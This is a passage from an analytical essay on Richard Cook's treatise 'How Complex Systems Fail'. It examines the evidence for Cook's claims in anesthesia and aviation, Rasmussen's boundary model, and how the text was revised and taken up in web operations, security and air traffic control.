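Previously, a separate device had displayed each kind of measurement. The new system put everything on one screen, with windows and menus that physicians could arrange as they liked. Woods and colleagues report that physicians had to call up related measurements one after another and clear away windows that piled up and could cover something important. This extra work tended to come at the worst moments, because a patient in trouble needs closer watching and the team has more to discuss. They use the term "clumsy automation" for technology that helps when people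 have time to spare but adds work when they are busy.

The physicians coped in two ways. They changed the device's setup (the researchers call this system tailoring), mainly by giving each measurement a fixed place on the screen, much as the old equipment had done. They also changed their own habits (task tailoring), for example by dealing with the computer in quiet periods and sticking to a few familiar routes through the menus. They gave up much of the flexibility that was supposed to be the system's advantage.

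This is good evidence that new equipment creates new work and that practitioners take it on, but weak evidence for the rest of claim 14. Twenty-two operations are too few to measure how often a rare catastrophe happens, and some of the trouble may have been temporary because the physicians were still learning the system.

Other research from the time is mixed. *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography* (1997) also concerns anesthesia for heart surgery. Electronic records saved a little time in one phase of the operation and had no effect on vigilance or workload. Ultrasound imaging of the heart through the esophagus was associated with a higher workload and possibly lower vigilance. *"Human Factors" Improve Safety*, an Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter article that covers Cook's presentation of the monitoring study, also describes a display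 that combined several measurements into one geometric shape. In trials, anesthesiologists did better with it than with conventional displays, even with little practice. Combining measurements on one screen is evidently not the problem in itself. Woods and colleagues similarly attribute the harm to how designers use a technology.

The monitoring study did not include a catastrophe, but a case from aviation does. In 1992 an airliner crashed near Strasbourg after the crew apparently entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different mode, so the entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. British Airways had previously had a similar incident with the same type of aircraft, and another airline had had two. British Airways' training captains had responded by devising their own training. The airline's head of safety later objected that they were using people's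 adaptability "to make up for a shortfall in the system". The training was a sensible adaptation in the sense of claim 12, but it left the design unchanged.

Cockpit automation may have prevented more crashes than it caused, so even the Strasbourg crash does not show that airlines were wrong to adopt it. Cook writes that the catastrophes new technology introduces are "not uncommonly" worse than the failures it removes, but he gives no figures for either group.

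Cook held to this view in later work. He served on the panel that produced the National Academies' *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), and the report's account of how operators adapt closely follows claim 12. According to Adaptive Capacity Labs, he wrote a dissent because he thought the panel was too weak on the risks of badly designed hospital software.

### Work between three boundaries

Claim 16 is "Safety is a characteristic of systems and not of their components." Cook means that a hospital's safety is not located in any one person, device or department, and that it changes as conditions change. A model by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people control hazardous technology, makes this easier to picture. Cook and Rasmussen later applied the model to hospitals.

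In the model, the state of the hospital is a point that moves inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the hospital fails financially; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they can do; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push the point away from financial failure and staff push it away from overwork, so together they push it toward accidents. The exact position of the accident boundary is uncertain, and only an accident shows clearly where it is. Organizations therefore keep to a limit some way inside it, called the marginal boundary. *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety* (Cook, 2015) defines crossing the margin as an incident and crossing the boundary itself as an accident.

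When people cross the margin and nothing happens, they tend to move it outward. Cook and Rasmussen call this marginal creep. The rule that one anesthesiologist stays free for trauma is such a margin. A hospital that broke the rule every weekend would probably get through a year without harm, and after that few people would still think of breaking it as a risk.

Risk also depends on how far the point can jump. "Going solid" is nuclear industry slang for a steam boiler that has filled with water, which makes it suddenly hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen use the term for a hospital with every bed full. In one such hospital, a patient could not leave the operating room after routine surgery because the recovery room was full. One of the patients there was waiting for an intensive-care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied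 by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to pick him up. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks.

No single department had failed, as one would expect from claim 16. The case also complicates Perrow's classification of organizations by how tightly their parts depend on each other. Cook and Rasmussen think hospitals are usually loosely coupled, because a unit with spare beds can take another unit's overflow, but become tightly coupled when they fill up. A hospital can therefore change category within weeks. Its managers may have little reason to change it back, since a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

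In claim 17, "People continuously create safety", Cook credits people at work with keeping the point away from the boundary. They do it mostly with well-practiced routines and occasionally by inventing something. In the infusion pump incident, the physicians chose an ideal drug to raise the patient's blood pressure without knowing what was lowering it. But in Rasmussen's model, people's ordinary adjustments also carry the system toward accidents, which Cook doesn't mention in claim 17. The team that had to call off an operation had started the anesthetic without a confirmed bed because that had become routine.

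The model is largely untested. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that there were few research results on the subject and that nobody had a good measure of when a hospital goes solid. A manager can use the model to describe a drift toward accidents but not to tell how far it has gone.

### Can a hospital buy safety?

Under claim 16 Cook also writes that "Safety cannot be purchased or manufactured". Anesthesiology, his own specialty, is an obvious test of that claim. From the 1980s on, hospitals bought pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, and the profession adopted standards for monitoring. Many anesthesiologists believe that deaths then fell sharply.

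The best-known figures come from *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine report, which said deaths had fallen from 2 per 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 to 300,000, a factor of 40 to 60. Mark Warner, then president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, described a smaller fall in Becker's ASC's *ASA President Dr. Mark Warner Discusses Evolution of Anesthesia Safety*. He said that a relatively healthy patient's risk of dying within a day of surgery had gone from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 120,000. Clinical Anesthesia Procedures' *Safety in Anesthesia* (2019) puts anesthetic deaths in the developed world at 0.5 to 1 per 100,000. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 1999) was more cautious. It said mortality was at least ten times lower than in the 1950s, did not commit to a reason, and estimated from Australian data that anesthetic mishaps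 still killed between 200 and 1,100 Americans a year.

These figures do not all measure the same thing, and the large fall may not be real. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse reviewed studies of anesthetic mortality from 1966 to 2000 and added recent data from two university practices. He concluded that mortality had stayed fairly stable in recent decades and that there was too little evidence for the reported decline, because definitions and sources varied too much between studies. An earlier APSF article, *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, called the American data "meager at best", though it too reported wide agreement that deaths had declined.

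Definitions matter so much because the deaths are rare. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, reviewers would find about five in a study of a million anesthetics. If they attributed two or three of those to the surgery or the underlying disease, the rate would fall by about half.

A defender of Cook can cite this dispute but does not have to rely on it. Even if the fall is real, other changes came in along with the monitors. Warner also credits less invasive surgery and techniques that reduce blood loss. A review in *The Lancet*, reported by the Canadian university news service Western News, found that deaths around surgery had declined in both rich and poor countries. The review's lead author credits better equipment, but also better treatment of patients' diseases, checklists and strong hospital infrastructure.

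The defender can also appeal to the "law of stretched systems" that Cook and Rasmussen quote, under which people use every improvement to do more. If surgeons used safer anesthesia to operate on sicker patients, deaths could stay level even though anesthesia was safer for each patient. This would reconcile Lagasse's finding with the profession's confidence in its monitors. But the defender would also be conceding that a purchase had made anesthesia safer for any given patient, which Cook denies.

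The *Lancet* review also suggests that money buys some safety, since death rates remain two to three times higher in developing countries. The same spending can buy different amounts of safety, because a monitor does little good if nobody has time to look at it. Claim 16 is right that the benefit of equipment depends on the people using it, but if it means that equipment cannot help, it is wrong.

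### Finding the edge without going over it

The last claim is "Failure free operations require experience with failure." Cook wants practitioners to recognize the "edge of the envelope", the region where performance starts to deteriorate, becomes hard to predict or is difficult to recover. He also wants them to know whether their actions move the system toward that edge or away from it. In Rasmussen's terms, they need to know where the operating point and the boundary are.

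People in a safe workplace get little practice at this, and the experience they do get can mislead them. A team that leaves nobody free for trauma, weekend after weekend, gains plenty of experience but may only become more confident. Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would solve the problem, because people under pressure tend to use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practice near it.

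Simulators let people do this without harming anyone, and anesthesiologists use realistic ones to rehearse crises. But an instructor can only program a failure that somebody has thought of, and the failures in claim 14 are hard to foresee. Cook and Woods also noted that people most easily lose track of a situation when it changes rapidly and several forces act at once, and that these conditions are extremely difficult to reproduce convincingly in a laboratory.

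Cook himself designed a simulation with a different purpose. Adaptive Capacity Labs describes *The New Arctic Air Crash* as a role-play that begins 24 hours after an airline accident and draws on the official investigation of a real crash in Canada. Cook ran it with clinicians and managers from every level of the veterans' hospitals in Ohio. The crash looks at first like human error, but as more information comes out, the players discover the pressures that had trapped the crew. The exercise teaches people to investigate better, which fits claims 7 and 8, but it gives them little feel for the edge of safe operation in their own work.

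Cook's bench test of the infusion controller came closer, because it let people who used such devices learn, with no patient attached, exactly how one delivers a drug while switched off. Supervised work is another way, because a resident can get into real difficulty with an experienced colleague there to take over. But supervision takes up the expert time that claim 13 describes as scarce, and a hospital with three residents and one senior anesthesiologist on a busy weekend has very little of it. The treatise contains no evidence that teams trained in any of these ways have fewer accidents.

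## How the text is built, and how it was revised and republished

The treatise gives no data for its other claims either, and describes no cases. The infusion pump, the weekend of emergency operations and the study of the new monitor are in other publications. Cook wrote one paragraph of about 60 to 140 words under each of the eighteen headings, for a total of roughly 1,500 words.

He added two footnotes. In the note to claim 7, he supports his remark about blame with a book on accidents and liability among the Huli, a people of Papua New Guinea, and an unpublished sociology dissertation. These are the only works he cites from outside his own group. In the note to claim 8, he says, without a citation, that hindsight bias affects all human thinking about past events. A reading list of seven works follows claim 18, but he does not indicate which work supports which claim. The list does not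 include the 1996 study of the heart-surgery monitor, which bears directly on claim 14.

### Eighteen headings

Each heading is a complete assertion, so a reader can get the argument from the headings alone, which total about 150 words. The blogger Elvis Chidera's 2022 summary of Cook's treatise mostly lists the headings, because Chidera considered the text succinct enough already.

The headings are blunter than the paragraphs. Cook heads claim 14 with the unqualified statement that change introduces new forms of failure, but in the paragraph below he writes that new technologies "often" open paths to catastrophe. In a 2009 blog post on Cook's treatise, the web engineer John Allspaw agreed with claim 14 but complained that operations teams often used it to say "No!" to change, when they should have been working with developers to make each change less risky.

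Quoting a heading alone can also leave out its premises. Someone who quotes only claim 7, for example, gives the conclusion without claim 3, the assumption that most needs checking.

Cook names no hospital, machine or date, so readers supply cases from their own work. This is probably the main reason the text reached so many fields. But finding cases that fit is a poor test of the claims, because a reader who looks for failures that match a list will find some, and may not think of the failures that had one plain cause.

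### From card stock to the web

If the two pages of card stock that Adaptive Capacity Labs describes already held all eighteen paragraphs, each page had about 750 words, which is dense but readable. Revision D, the version that spread on the web, is four pages long, is dated 21 April 2000, and lists the copyright years 1998, 1999 and 2000.

Cook never published the treatise in a journal. A website on psychological safety describes it as an internal technical note, but one that has become one of the most quoted documents in safety. Because no journal fixed a date, citations differ. That website uses 1998, the first copyright year, while the computing blogger Adrian Colyer writes "Cook 2000", using the year of Revision D. Chidera gives 2002. Judging by the revision letters, revisions E and F appeared between 2000 and 2018, so one of them may be dated 2002, or Chidera's date may be a mistake.

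Citations that give different years for the treatise may refer to the same text. Cook stated in Revision G, the corrected version of 1 June 2018, that the substance of the body text had not changed since 1998. Revision D's reading list includes two works from 1999 and one from 2000, which he almost certainly added after 1998. This is consistent with his statement, which covers only the body text.

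### A chapter for web engineers

Allspaw found the treatise in 2009 through Benjamin Black's recommendation. He thought everyone in his industry should have to read it, though he was not sure Cook had meant it to apply to websites. In *Resilience Engineering*, a 2011 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he says he was lucky to persuade Cook to allow a reprint.

The reprint is chapter 7 of Allspaw and Robbins's *Web Operations* (2010), a collection of essays and interviews by people who ran large websites. In his introduction, Allspaw recalls first thinking that Cook had written the piece specifically for his field, and that he kept remembering breakdowns he had dealt with. He announced on Kitchen Soap that the book's royalties would go to 826 Valencia, which helps young people with their writing.

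Cook wrote an extra part for O'Reilly's *Web Operations*. The table of contents on the publisher's page lists the part's eleven headings, of which six are warnings and five are instructions. Cook warns operators that it will be hard to tell that a system has failed, and then hard to tell what has failed. Any useful response will come late, and tempers will flare. Maintenance will cause many new failures, and restoring data from a backup can be dangerous in itself. He tells operators to write test procedures that front-line staff can use, manage operations daily, control maintenance, assess performance regularly and be a customer of their own service.

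This is more practical than the eighteen claims, which contain hardly any instructions. The warning about backups also qualifies claim 2, where Cook counts backup systems simply as defenses.

Other chapters are harder to reconcile with his. The preface describes one as a guide to good postmortems and root cause analysis, but Cook calls root cause analysis fundamentally wrong in claim 7. Another chapter recommends releasing new code often, in small batches. That can be consistent with claim 14, but only if small changes are easier to understand and undo and somebody is watching after each one.

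In *Working at the Center of the Cyclone*, a talk to software managers in London, Cook (2018) gave a good example of how hard it is to tell that a system has failed. He had asked a team how long its repairs took, and someone answered that an incident that morning had lasted 37 minutes. When Cook asked for the story, it began a couple of weeks earlier, when the system had started behaving strangely.

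Allspaw noted in 2011 that accidents in his field, software, did not harm or kill people. Claims 1 and 6 therefore apply only loosely to most websites, where the usual catastrophe is lost business. Claims 5 and 18 may fit software better than medicine. Cook told his London audience that something in their systems was always broken, and that ordinary firms had one to five acknowledged incidents a day. That is between 365 and about 1,800 a year, compared with the four incidents in his infusion pump research. An engineer at such a firm can get plenty of experience with failure without much harm, which an anesthesiologist cannot. But Cook did not say how many firms he had counted, and the companies he studied had joined a group that investigated such incidents, so they may not be typical.

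### The Velocity talk

Allspaw also helped organize Velocity, a conference for people who run websites, where Cook spoke in June 2012. A patient-safety website lists the talk under the title of the treatise, though it was not a reading of the eighteen claims. According to Jack Vinson's blog post *How Complex Systems Don’t Fail* (2014), Cook introduced the talk under that altered title and spent about half an hour on why systems fail less often than they seemingly should.

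A summary in High Scalability's *Designing for Resiliency will be so 2013* includes the kind of case that the treatise lacks. A hospital replaced all its pumps at once, and a year later 20 percent of them failed at the same time. The software had to be upgraded within a year, which nobody had noticed, and pumps without the upgrade accepted no new commands. The story illustrates claim 14 well. It fits claim 3 less well, because a single deadline stopped many pumps together, much as the shared power supply did in the invented hospital.

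Most of the talk was about design, which Cook hardly discusses in the treatise. He contrasted the system people imagine, a fixed diagram, with the one operators find, which constantly changes and needs adjusting. Designers pursue reliability through redundancy, layers of defense and hidden detail. Cook also wanted resilience, the ability to absorb a disturbance, recover quickly and sacrifice minor goals to save important ones. At three in the morning only the operators are there to do this, so designers should trust them with the controls and let them see how the system works inside. According to catwell's partial transcript, *Richard Cook (on resilience of complex systems)* (2012), he called the black box "a deep mistake".

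High Scalability objected that developers cannot deliver this because they build complex systems piece by piece, and nobody ever understands the whole well enough to make it fully visible. The objection is fair if the demand is for complete openness, but operators often need to see much less. At the hospital they needed to see one date, and in the infusion pump case, whether the drug was flowing.

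Cook spoke at Velocity again in 2013. Data Center Knowledge's *The Experience* (2013) reported on the talk alongside the troubles of HealthCare.gov, the new federal insurance website that many people could not get into. It quotes the remark "Every system always operates at its capacity", which restates the law of stretched systems. Around 2015 Cook returned to Ohio State University to study software failures with Woods and Allspaw, and the three later worked together at Adaptive Capacity Labs.

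### Security, finance and AI

In February 2013 the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to Cook's treatise on his widely read blog, calling it a "good summary list". He thought it was fundamentally, though not directly, about security, because any real security system is complex.

A chip designer gave an example in the comments that fits claim 15. Attackers can work out a chip's secrets from small changes in the power it draws, so the designer had added regulators to smooth those changes out. A junior engineer then showed that the regulators leaked information about their own state, which let an attacker measure the power very accurately and made the problem worse than it had been without them.

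Schneier's post is too short to cover how security differs from medicine. In a hospital, faults mostly combine by chance, but an attacker looks for them and combines them on purpose. Claim 3, that catastrophe requires multiple failures, is therefore much less reassuring in security, and claim 6, that catastrophe is "always just around the corner", is closer to the truth.

The text also reached people who write about the economy. In 2011 a reader thanked Allspaw for sharing the chapter online and linked to it from a post about the US economy. The finance blog Naked Capitalism reposted the text in August 2015 with a commentary on people who use institutions for their own advancement and expect to be gone when trouble comes. Such people are a difficulty for claim 17, where Cook assumes that people at work want the system to stay safe. Farnam Street, a website for general readers, advised reading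 Cook critically because people who answer complexity with more complexity create hidden risks, which is close to what Cook says in claim 15.

The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) lists the treatise among the readings for its chapter on complex systems. The chapter treats AI systems, and the societies that use them, as complex systems in which interventions often have unintended side effects, an idea close to claims 14 and 15.

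### Revision G and the website

Revision G reached air traffic controllers through *Learning from Everyday Work* (2020), the winter 2020–2021 issue of HindSight. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organization for air traffic management in Europe, publishes the magazine, whose main readers are front-line staff. The editor, Steven Shorrock, estimated that safety specialists spend around 90 percent of their working time on abnormal and unwanted events, and he wanted them to study ordinary work too.

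The magazine's presentation of Cook's text suits that theme. The editors printed three quotations in large type, from claims 5, 10 and 12, all about people keeping a system running rather than catastrophe. In the foreword, Tony Licu, who heads a EUROCONTROL safety unit, writes that aviation has so few accidents that organizations seem stuck waiting for one before they can learn anything. This problem also affects claim 18.

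HindSight left out the footnotes and the reading list, so a controller who wants the evidence has little to follow up except the mention of *Behind Human Error* in a note about the author. The introduction, adapted from Cook's subtitle, refers to a new understanding of "safety" where he had written "Patient Safety". The broader term suits the new readers, and Cook had always written about transport and power generation as well as medicine.

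The treatise also has a website of its own, whose address spells out the title. The wording there differs from both Revision D and the magazine:

| Passage | Revision D | HindSight (Revision G) | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle ends with | "Patient Safety" | "safety" | "Patient Safety" |
| Claim 1 | "by the own nature" | same error | same error |
| Claim 7, heading | "attribution accident to a 'root cause'" | same error | "attribution to a 'root cause'" |
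| Claim 7, paragraph | "necessary insufficient" | same error | "necessarily insufficient" |
| Claim 14 | "maybe actually create" | same error | same error |
| Footnotes | two | none | two |

Cook writes in a note in Revision G that he corrected typos "where recognized", but he evidently missed many. Compared with Revision D, the magazine's text has a new comma in claim 9 and a new hyphen in claim 17, but the more noticeable mistakes remain. *Web Operations* had already corrected claim 1 and the heading of claim 7 in 2010. The website corrects that heading too, but misspells "Laboratory" under Cook's name.

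One of the website's corrections changes the meaning of a sentence in claim 7. Going by claim 3, Cook almost certainly meant that each contributor to an accident is "necessary but insufficient", but the website has "necessarily insufficient". The new wording means that no contributor could ever have been enough alone, which the shared power supply in the invented hospital contradicts. It also loses the point that the accident needed every one of its contributors. Anyone who quotes the sentence should check it against claim 3.

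The note in Revision G also allows anyone to reproduce the treatise for non-commercial use, as long as they print all of it, unchanged, with the copyright notice. Read literally, these terms do not even allow a reprinter to correct the error "by the own nature". The magazine's cuts and the website's corrections both go beyond the terms, though Cook may have agreed to either. Anyone who wants to use the text commercially, or presumably to translate or excerpt it, has to contact the author, but since Cook's death in 2022 it has not been obvious whom to ask.
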